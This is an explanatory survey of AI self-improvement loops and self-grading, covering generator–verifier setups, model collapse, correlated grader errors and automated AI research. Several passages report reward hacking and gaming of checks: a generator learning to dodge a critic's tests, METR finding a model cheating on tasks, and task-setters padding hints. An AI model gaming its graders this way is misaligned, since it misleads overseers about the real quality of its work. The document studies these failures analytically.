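Verus guarantees that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is worth meeting. For example, a specification for sorting might require the output to be in ascending order without requiring it to contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns a list of zeros would satisfy it. Bad specifications fill the training data with correct solutions to pointless problems, and only the difficulty label penalises this.

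### With only the model's own judgement

R-Zero, which appeared in August 2025, treats the majority answer among the generator's attempts as correct, rather than checking answers with a program. This limits it to problems whose answers are easy to compare, mostly in mathematics. If the generator makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, R-Zero trains it to make that mistake more often.

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested R-Zero alongside a new method. Chengsong Huang led both projects. On Qwen3-8B-Base, an untuned model with 8 billion parameters, R-Zero raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 7.2% to 13.3%. But the model got worse at following instructions, and its average over seven measures fell from 34.0% to 32.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores on all seven measures fell.

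G-Zero extends self-set tasks to requests with no definite answer, such as advice or a short story. The task-setter writes a request *q* and a hint *h*. The generator *G* answers without seeing the hint, producing the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₜ in order, *T* of them altogether. The reward measures how much less likely the generator would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint:

δ = (1/*T*) Σₜ [ log *G*(*a*ₜ | *q*, earlier tokens) − log *G*(*a*ₜ | *q*, *h*, earlier tokens) ]

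δ is near zero when the request is easy enough for the generator to handle without the hint, or when the request is hard but the hint is empty. A large δ therefore suggests a hard request and a hint that adds new information. As the generator learns from the hints, the same hints produce a smaller δ.

The task-setter could still exploit the scoring, for instance by padding its hints, so Huang and colleagues subtract two penalties. The first is 0.03 for every 100 characters in a hint beyond the first 200. The second is the share of the batch that closely resembles the request, so if 16 of 64 requests are near-copies, each loses 0.25. That is large compared with the average δ of the pairs used in training, which was around 0.05.

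δ does not measure whether the hint improved the answer. A hint that the Earth is flat might change an answer about geography as much as a good hint would. The generator learns to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint to the one it wrote without it, so the method relies on hints being helpful on average. Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because the hint in those pairs may have revealed the answer.

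Both models improved slightly over two rounds, with Qwen gaining about 1.5 points and Llama about 1.1 on the seven-measure average. Four of the seven measures are versions of one instruction-following test, so that test counts heavily in the average. Qwen's average on the two mathematics contests rose from 8.8% to 11.8% in the first round and did not change in the second. Less than a fifth of the training pairs were about mathematics or code, so the first-round gain probably came largely from other kinds of request. Reed's argument is about transfer in the opposite direction, from checkable to uncheckable work, so this result is not direct evidence for or against it.

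People also contributed to G-Zero, despite its name. They wrote a prompt that lists the kinds of request to produce and asks for little mathematics, and they chose the limits on length and repetition. *On-Policy Self-Training*, a preprint from October 2026, describes a model that writes its own problems from topic descriptions. It similarly argues that with each earlier training method "external supervision is relocated rather than removed".

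A third system, also from October 2026, has a model set its own way of working instead of its own tasks. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.6-27B and 12 research-programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written. For each training task, the model wrote a plan for a team of copies of itself, specifying each copy's job, the order of work, and what each copy hands over. It carried out the plan, compared the result with its best so far, and revised the plan. It then ran the best plan 18 times, ranked the results itself, and trained on the top 15 with the plan removed from the prompt. The researchers ran this cycle twice.

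On three test tasks, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the once-trained model's work to the original's in 53.9% of comparisons, and the twice-trained model's work in 69.9%. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. Scores rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning research. On DSBench, a data-science test, the change from 0.473 to 0.482 was well within the variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%.

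The model also became a better judge, although it had trained only on attempts at tasks. Its verdicts agreed with those of the two stronger models 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. If this holds up, it is evidence against the pessimistic view that a model doesn't get better at judging as it gets better at solving, at least for a model of this size. Some of the gains probably come from learning to delegate. When the prompt did not mention a team, the original model handed work to copies of itself in 1 of 110 runs. After one cycle it did so in 48, and after two in 87. Gains from this source will end quite soon, because a model that already delegates in every run can't improve further by learning to delegate.

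### From random settings

All these systems start with a model trained on a great deal of human text. Cowsik and colleagues instead started with two small, randomly initialized networks, a task-setter and a learner. The task-setter writes short programs in a language with eight basic instructions and ten shorthand ones. The language is universal, meaning its programs can produce any pattern a computer can produce. A simulated machine runs each program, and the learner trains to predict the output bytes.

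The reward has to separate learnable patterns from random noise, and the researchers settled on this one after trying several at small scale:

*r* = |⟨∇*L*(*y*), *P* ⊙ (*θ*½ − *θ*)⟩|

Here *y* is the program's output and ∇*L*(*y*) describes how the learner's parameters would have to change to predict it better. *θ* is the learner's current parameters, *θ*½ is its parameters halfway through the run so far, and *P* rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does. The reward is large when learning *y* would continue a change the learner has already been making. A sequence the learner has mastered earns little because it requires almost no change, and noise earns little because the changes it requires have no consistent direction. A pattern unlike anything the learner has met would also earn little, which is a drawback.

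The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of real text, images, speech and melodies all improved with more compute. A learner trained on randomly chosen programs improved far more slowly. The task-setter was writing programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. To check that the tasks themselves got better, the researchers trained new learners on programs from different stages of the task-setter's training. Programs from later stages produced better learners.

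The learner's prediction error *L* followed a curve of this form as the compute *C* grew:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *AC*^(−α)

where *E*, *A* and α are constants that differ between kinds of data. The learner keeps improving on such a curve but pays more for each step. If α were 0.25, for instance, halving the distance to the floor *E* would take 16 times the compute, and halving it again would take another 16 times.

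Cowsik and colleagues explain the floor by saying that self-play can teach only part of what a model learns from natural data. It can teach structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting, but not facts particular to one world. The researchers present the method as a possible supplement to human data. Their experiment was small, with models under 25 million parameters. They also chose some of its settings according to how well the learner predicted real text and DNA, so outside data had a slight influence, though the learner never trained on it.

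### Definite answers and open-ended prompts

Qi and colleagues tested self-grading on its own. They gave the model problems without answers and had it grade its own attempts. Their main test used logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 solved 31.0% of puzzles with two to eight people. It then attempted puzzles with two or three people, judged each attempt several times, and trained to prefer attempts it had mostly judged correct over those it had mostly judged incorrect. Its score rose to 40.7%. One round of the same training with an answer key gave a score of 46.6%.

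The researchers repeated the experiment with 20,000 prompts that included proofs and science questions, many of which have no answer that a program can check. This time the model's score on the standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. It gained 2.9 percentage points on word problems with tables and lost 0.2 on grade-school problems. Qi and colleagues suspect that open-ended prompts allow plausible but flawed reasoning that the model cannot tell from sound reasoning.

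The model gained 9.7 points on the puzzles and 1.6 on the mathematics problems, but it had fewer mathematics errors to begin with. It eliminated about 14% of its errors on the puzzles and about 7% on the mathematics problems, which is a smaller contrast. Also, only the puzzle test used the same kind of problem as the training. Qi and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the verifier's mistakes from the effect of this difference between training and test.

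Their most encouraging result came from the larger 12-billion-parameter model. When it could comment on its attempts and revise them, its puzzle score rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with the answer key. The 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from revision and often turned right answers into wrong ones, so a closed loop may need a model of some minimum ability. But when the researchers allowed 32 attempts at each puzzle instead of one, self-graded training made little difference to the share of puzzles solved at least once. It mostly made the models more reliable on puzzles they could already solve some of the time.

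### Model collapse

Models that train on their own output can get worse, not just stop improving. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of models trains on text from earlier ones, the rarer kinds of content disappear and the models degrade. Later work found that keeping the original human data in the training set prevents this collapse. A simple example shows why, and why avoiding collapse is not the same as improving.

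Suppose a model estimates a population's average height from *n* real measurements, each with variance σ². The estimate has variance σ²/*n*. The model then generates *n* heights scattered around its estimate, and a successor learns only from these. Each generation adds a new sampling error of the same size, so after *t* generations the variance is *t*σ²/*n*, which grows without limit.

Now suppose that each generation adds its invented heights to the pool and keeps the real ones. By generation *t*, the new batch makes up only 1/*t* of the pool, so its sampling error counts for only 1/*t* as much. The variance becomes

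(σ²/*n*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. The estimates no longer drift away, but none of them is expected to be better than the first.

A verifier can change this. Suppose it accepts a height *x* with probability exp(−(*x* − *c*)²/2σ²), which favours heights near some value *c*. The accepted heights are centred halfway between the model's estimate and *c*, so each generation moves the estimate halfway to *c* on average, and old errors fade instead of piling up. If *c* is the true average, the model improves on its first estimate without any more real data. If *c* is wrong, the model ends up near *c* however good its first estimate was. If the model is its own verifier, *c* is always its current estimate, so old errors are not corrected and they pile up again, though half as fast as without a verifier.

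Self-verification can therefore prevent collapse in this example only if the model's judgement is steadier than its output, and it leads to improvement only if that judgement is also more accurate. These are assumptions about the model, and repeating the loop does not make them true.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of G-Zero that depends on a similar assumption. With enough rounds and enough varied data, at least one of the models along the way comes within about

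ε + √η

of the best achievable score, where the number of training pairs needed grows as 1/ε² and η measures how often the hint made the answer worse. If bad hints are common, η is large and the guarantee is worth little. The proof also assumes that a simple linear formula gives the quality of every answer. It does not promise that the last model is the good one, and the "best achievable score" includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. The theorem therefore supports improvement up to some point near where the model began, and does not address whether it can go on past that.

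### Have any of the gains failed to flatten?

Several of these experiments report scores after each round or cycle. The table gives a selection, in percent:

| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, logic puzzles (Qi and colleagues) | 31.0 | 40.7 | 43.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of seven measures (Huang and colleagues) | 34.0 | 35.0 | 35.4 | |
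| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same average (Huang and colleagues) | 42.8 | 43.1 | 43.9 | |
| Qwen3.6-27B, ScienceAgentBench (Lee and colleagues) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 | |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Lee and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 35.2 | |

Gemma's gains shrank from 9.7 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The last gain is doubtful because the score rose with only one of the four thresholds Qi and colleagues tried for how many verdicts had to agree. It fell with the other three.

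Two results go the other way. Llama gained more from the second round of G-Zero than from the first, but nearly all of the extra gain came from one measure, in which another language model judged replies to general requests. The second cycle of Lee and colleagues' method also looks stronger than the first. The twice-trained model won 60.8% of its comparisons with the once-trained model, which had won only 53.9% against the original. These win rates correspond to Elo gains of about 76 and 27 points, or 103 in total, but the twice-trained model's 69.9% win rate against the original corresponds to about 146. Results from three test tasks are evidently too rough for such a small difference in gains to mean much, and two cycles cannot establish a trend.

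A system can succeed even if its gains flatten. AlphaGo Zero's gains flattened, but by then it was far stronger than any human player. Wilf and colleagues' loop, in which Verus checked every solution, was still improving at the largest scale they tried, though each step required twice as many problems as the last. Cowsik and colleagues' learner also kept improving, but needed increasing resources to do so. None of the systems that relied on their own judgement has run for long enough, or been tested broadly enough, to show that its gains continue.

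Qi and colleagues' puzzle results also show why Gemma's improvement slowed. After two self-graded rounds, Gemma scored 43.3%. A third self-graded round raised this to 44.1% at best, while a third round graded with the answer key raised it to 52.6%. Gemma could still learn a good deal from the same easy puzzles, but its own grading no longer helped much.

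## Where self-grading fails

Gemma gained little from its own grading after two rounds, although it could still learn from an answer key. Self-grading can fail when the grader makes the same mistakes as the generator or lacks a fact it needs. It is also difficult in work where the real result arrives years later or people disagree about what counts as good. Training makes these problems worse because it pushes the generator towards whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

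### Shared blind spots

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues gave six small open models questions about medical images from five datasets, then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh session. The verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time on average, close to chance, and the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

A lenient grader would accept most wrong answers, whoever wrote them. To separate leniency from self-agreement, Jin and colleagues had six models each judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote them. They adjusted for how lenient each grader was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a grader that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

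The researchers also ran a five-turn loop in which a model revised its answers in response to its own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. These results are probably close to a worst case, because the models were small and medical images are unusually hard for them. The verifier approved wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones.

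Much stronger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten attempts at each task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

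Using a different model as the grader helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks. Among 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since the best models will tend to agree on the true answer and the comparison counts that as a shared error.

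Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured what such similarity does to grading. They defined the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would choose the same option if they answered independently. Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on about 81% by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is about 0.36.

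Nine models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of that reflects real quality, since accurate models resemble each other. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge rated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 71% correct and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 67% correct, although the Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

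Both groups found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They studied models from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain whether the trend has continued. If it has, two leading models now grade less independently of each other than two weaker models did.

### Facts the model never learned

Song and colleagues found almost no generation–verification gap on trivia, but in *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre found a gap that opens and closes as a model learns.

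Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. After every pass through the sentences, they asked the models to state each fact and, separately, to judge true and false answers to the same question. Every model learned to check the facts before it could state them. With enough further training, nearly all could do both. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated material, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, but much of the ability to check them survived.

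The researchers also replaced some answers with new ones. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new as correct. A model like this passes outdated answers when used as a grader, and more training on the new fact does not fix this, because nothing in the text marks the old answer as false.

To see whether leading models behave the same way, Davidson and his co-authors asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models about share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They made the false answers by altering the true ones, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. These are averages over the three subjects:

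| Model | States the fact | Accepts the true answer | Rejects a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

The two larger models had useful judgement about facts they could not always recall. GPT-5.4 accepted true answers 2.3 times as often as false ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 4.8 times as often. By the odds formula, filtering at these ratios would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy from 45% to about 65% and Gemini's from 65% to about 90%. Those figures are probably too high for self-grading, because a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible. The models were not tested on filtering their own answers.

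The gap between stating a fact and checking it depended on how much had been written about the fact. The models could neither state nor check the numbers from the oldest lottery draws, which few people ever wrote about, but they could do both for recent share prices. The gap appeared for facts with coverage between these extremes. This may reconcile the study with Song and colleagues' result, because a test made up of very familiar and very obscure facts would show almost no gap.

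Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not help it recall more of the facts; it recalled 45% at both settings. It accepted more of the true answers (90%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%), so the extra reasoning mostly made it more likely to accept an answer, true or false.

### Results that come too late

In laboratory science, business and politics, the facts that would settle a question may not exist yet. In medicine, for example, observational studies had led many doctors to believe that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women's hearts. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial with more than 16,000 participants, stopped its test of one common combination after about five years. The women who took it had more heart disease than those who did not. A model trained on the medical literature of 2001 would probably have graded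 advice to prescribe the treatment as sound, and so would most other models trained on that literature.

Even when results arrive, there may be too few to learn from. Suppose one sales strategy succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. Detecting the difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 1,560 trials of each. A program can make that many attempts at a coding task in an afternoon. A company that attempts ten large sales a year would need 156 years to test each strategy. It could pool its results with those of other companies, as Reed expects AI developers to do, but customers and markets differ, so the pooled results would be harder to interpret.

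Developers tend to grade a document instead of the outcome of acting on it. APEX-Agents, for instance, marks memos and financial models against criteria that experts wrote. This catches wrong figures and missing sections, but a memo can meet every criterion and still recommend an acquisition that loses money.

### No agreed standard

Two good editors can disagree about a short story without either having made a mistake. For work like this, a grader's accuracy has no clear meaning, and waiting longer does not help.

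Davidson and his co-authors point to earlier findings that language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, much as many readers who admire Shakespeare could not write a sonnet. This is some reason for optimism about taste, because a model whose taste exceeds its ability has something to train towards.

When models agree, it is hard to tell whether they have good judgment or a shared habit. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair. The models may share a bias, but the human raters may also have had quirks of their own, because comparing two models with the same unusual human score makes both look wrong in the same direction. With an answer key, the researchers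 could have separated the two explanations.

Wenger and Kenett found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. A loop that rewards writing for resembling what the grader would have written would presumably narrow the range further. Scores would still rise, because the grader's taste is the only standard in the loop.

### What training does to an imperfect grader

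A fixed grader that does well on ordinary answers can do poorly as training changes the answers. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 38% contain errors that the grader always catches, and 2% contain errors that it never catches. The grader also rejects a tenth of the right answers because they look unusual. Its verdicts are correct 92% of the time, which most people would consider good.

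In each round, the model trains on the accepted answers and learns to write answers in the same proportions. The first round removes every error the grader can see, so accuracy jumps. After that, each round discards a tenth of the right answers and none of the hidden errors:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader accepts | 56% | 90% | 91% | 92% | 95% |
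| Answers that are right | 60% | 96% | 91% | 78% | 48% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 92% | 87% | 82% | 71% | 43% |

The grader's score rises in every round, while the real quality peaks early and then falls below where it started. The decline depends on the grader scoring errors it misses above some correct answers. If it accepted every correct answer, those errors would stay at about 3% and do little harm. Reinforcement learning may be more vulnerable than this example suggests, because it keeps sampling new answers and can find errors too rare to appear at the start.

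*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of decline. In its method, a generator writes a program, a second model called the critic proposes a test that the program is likely to fail, and an outside validator decides whether the test exposes a real error. When the researchers kept the critic fixed, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. A better generator would also leave fewer errors to find, but this one's score on a standard programming test rose only from 91.5% to 92.1%. Wu and colleagues report that the generator had learned to avoid the critic's tests by writing simpler or shorter programs.

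The results on biographies were less clear-cut. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote about 19.6 correct and 12.1 incorrect facts per biography. After training against a fixed critic, it wrote about 17.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect. The researchers count this as inflating the score by stating less, but a reader who wanted a short, reliable biography might call it an improvement.

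The same pressure applies to automatic checkers whose rules cover only part of the task. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lowest when those attempts count as failures and highest when they count as successes.

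The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, though both describe the same model on the same tasks. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The spread still shows how much a score can depend on reward hacking. It also shows that METR could detect cheating by some means other than the task's own score. A training loop that relied on that score alone would have rewarded cheating as well as legitimate solutions.

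In a closed loop, the verifier's mistakes may go unnoticed. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, researchers at a small company called AltSlate Labs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to screen a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics problems. A stronger model replaced the answers it rejected, and the small model trained on the replacements. The verifier estimated that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong in every round, but when checked against the answer key, the true figure was between 14% and 32%.

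In this case, training only on the hardest problems had damaged the small model, and the verifier's estimate did not reflect the damage. The model had not learned to exploit the verifier. The experiment used only one random seed, so the exact path may not repeat, but the gap is too large to be due to the choice of seed.

The verifier also missed a larger share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger, accepting 12% of them from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% from a model with 14 billion. These were separate models, not stages of one model's training. But if a model that improves in a loop also makes subtler mistakes, an unchanged grader will catch fewer of them.

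### Adding more graders

Voting among graders works well when their errors are independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, which makes this a somewhat unfair test of voting, but it still shows that a simple vote can miss much of the group's combined knowledge.

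A second reviewer can find errors that the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song Tae-Eun (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song excluded one set of reviews of doubtful origin after an audit of the records, so the numbers need independent confirmation.

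A model seems to gain more from training on another model's labels when the two models differ. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models gained more when the two made different mistakes. An AltSlate simulation combined four verifiers with independent blind spots and rejected any answer that one of them rejected, which reduced the errors that survived training from 25% to 14%. Real verifiers would presumably reduce errors less, since their blind spots overlap.

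A stronger grader catches more wrong answers but can also reject many correct ones. In AltSlate, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the grader on hard mathematics problems cut the share of wrong answers that got through from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

### Training the grader alongside the generator

In the full version of *RLAC*, the critic trains too. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, which is the same as meeting the one it is most likely to fail. The method therefore looks for

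max over generators, min over critics, of the average of *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*)

Here *s* is the request, *a* is the generator's answer and *c* is the criterion the critic picks. *R* is 1 if the validator finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The critic gets a reward for naming a real fault, and the generator gets one when the critic finds none.

When both models trained, the critic's success rate at finding errors in programs stayed above 39% instead of falling to 33.9%. The generator scored 93.3% on the programming test, versus 92.1% with a fixed critic. That difference is about two of the test's 164 problems, so the critic's steadier success rate is the stronger evidence.

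The method also needs fewer outside checks. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, it used about 77,000 checks against Wikipedia, compared with 439,000 for a method that checks every statement. The share of correct facts was slightly higher, at 88.9% against 86.7%. Part of the gain may be specific to the checker, which the researchers used for both training and the final test.

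A reliable outside judge is still necessary. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, the share of correct facts in the smaller model's biographies ended slightly below the untrained model's (60.7% against 61.9%).

### Giving the grader tools and sources

The most practical remedy may be to let the grader look things up. In *VeriHarness*, the same model acts as generator and grader, but the grader can open the source files, run calculations and compare ten attempts at the task. One copy of the model investigates the points on which the attempts disagree. Another looks for evidence against the points on which they agree. A third weighs the findings, chooses the best attempt and revises it. The researchers report these average scores over five benchmarks of office and programming work:

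| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Grader with files and tools, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, chosen with the benchmark's marks | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Voting added less than a point, while checking against sources and revising added more than six. About half of the gain from choosing an attempt came from access to the files, and the rest came from the procedure. Even with the procedure, the chosen attempts scored 11.1 points below a perfect judge's choices for Gemini and 9.4 points below for Claude. The method is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, roughly $4 each, before any checking.

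Choosing among attempts with VeriHarness helped little when all ten shared an error. On APEX-Agents tasks, it improved Opus's score by only 0.6 points where the attempts gave the same answer, compared with 6.1 where they differed. In about 70% of the shared errors that the grader missed, the grader had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came later.

This weakness shrank when the model wrote its own checking instructions after seeing the benchmark's marks on practice tasks. On new tasks, these instructions raised scores by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on a spreadsheet benchmark, compared with no instructions. Because the marks came from outside, the method gets more from a limited number of outside judgements but still depends on them.

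A grader with access to the evidence can still miss errors if it repeats the same reasoning. When Jin and colleagues had their models re-solve questions without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the mistake or were compatible with it. A narrower test worked better. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the verifier had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. A fuller version accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best method that re-solved the question.

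### Occasional outside checks

An occasional check by a person or an answer key has two uses, and the easier one is to reveal that the grader has gone wrong. In the AltSlate loop, a random sample of 100 answers would have contained at least 14 errors on average, while the verifier's estimate implied 3. A developer would need only a few such samples during a run to learn that the scores were no longer reliable.

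Repairing the grader takes many more checks. In the AltSlate simulation, checking a random 40% of items against the truth and training on the errors this exposed lowered the surviving errors only from 25% to 22%. Most of the checks went to items the verifier already judged correctly. Checking items that are more likely to contain hidden errors should be more efficient, and disagreement between attempts is one way to find such items. This method would miss errors on which every attempt agrees, so some checks would still have to be random.

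### Who can check what

Competition mathematics is trivial to mark with an answer key, but the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* says that without one, checking a solution is almost as hard as producing it. For code without tests, the post suggests having a model write tests from the instructions and then search for a program that passes them. This helps, but a model that misreads the instructions will probably write tests that contain the same mistake.

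The table gives the best check normally available in each domain. The times are rough and exclude the work of preparing the check unless noted.

| Domain | Who or what can check | Cost and delay | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker such as Lean | Usually seconds or minutes of computing, after somebody has written the proof in formal language | The formal statement is not quite the one people wanted proved |
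| Tested code | A test suite, with people to review what the tests leave out | Seconds to hours per run, plus the work of writing the tests | The program passes the tests without doing the whole job |
| Informal proof | Expert mathematicians, or a model trained on their marks | Hours to months for experts, minutes for a model | A subtle gap gets past every reading by the same model |
| Factual recall | Records and reference works | Seconds if a record exists, otherwise the cost of finding out | The grader accepts a plausible or outdated answer |
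| Writing | Readers and editors, who may disagree | Minutes to days per reader | The writing drifts towards the grader's habits |
| Laboratory science | Experiments | Days to years, with equipment and materials | A convincing hypothesis turns out to be false |
| Business decisions | Customers, competitors and the accounts | Months to years, usually with no second attempt | A well-argued plan gets a high mark and then loses money |

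## Can AI research be graded automatically?

AI research would span several rows of that table. Faster training code can be tested like any other code, while a theory of why models generalise can only be checked by experiments. The share of research in each row matters a great deal to the argument about closed loops, because Forethought's plan starts with automating AI research. If programs could check that research easily, the loop might keep going without any model having to grade essays, legal advice or business plans. Reed's doubt that researchers inside a data centre could recognise a better learning algorithm is largely a doubt about whether they could check that it was better.

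### What a stopwatch can settle

When a researcher rewrites part of the program that trains a language model, a computer can check whether training takes less time and whether the model still learns as much, as measured by its loss (its error in predicting text). It can do this for thousands of rewrites without human judgment. But these measurements don't show whether speed was the right thing to work on, whether a higher benchmark score reflects a real improvement, or whether a trick that works on a small model will work on one a thousand times larger.

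Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems where solutions can be scored. A language model alters programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores each new version, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists the system's uses in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels (small, heavily used routines).

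Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one kernel used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. A kernel that computes the same product in less time is an improvement. But judging by these percentages, the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even reducing its runtime to zero would have saved no more than that.

Writing the evaluator can take people a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules led it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing the first results. A loop that needs people to make these corrections is not fully automatic, even if a program does all the scoring.

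Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar task, which the company gives to every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

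The company warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a real-world training speedup. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging fruit. In this analogy, a big harvest from an untouched tree is weak evidence of how high the robot can reach.

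METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models started from the record of March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat a human baseline on the same contest in May.

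### Open problems with a fixed score

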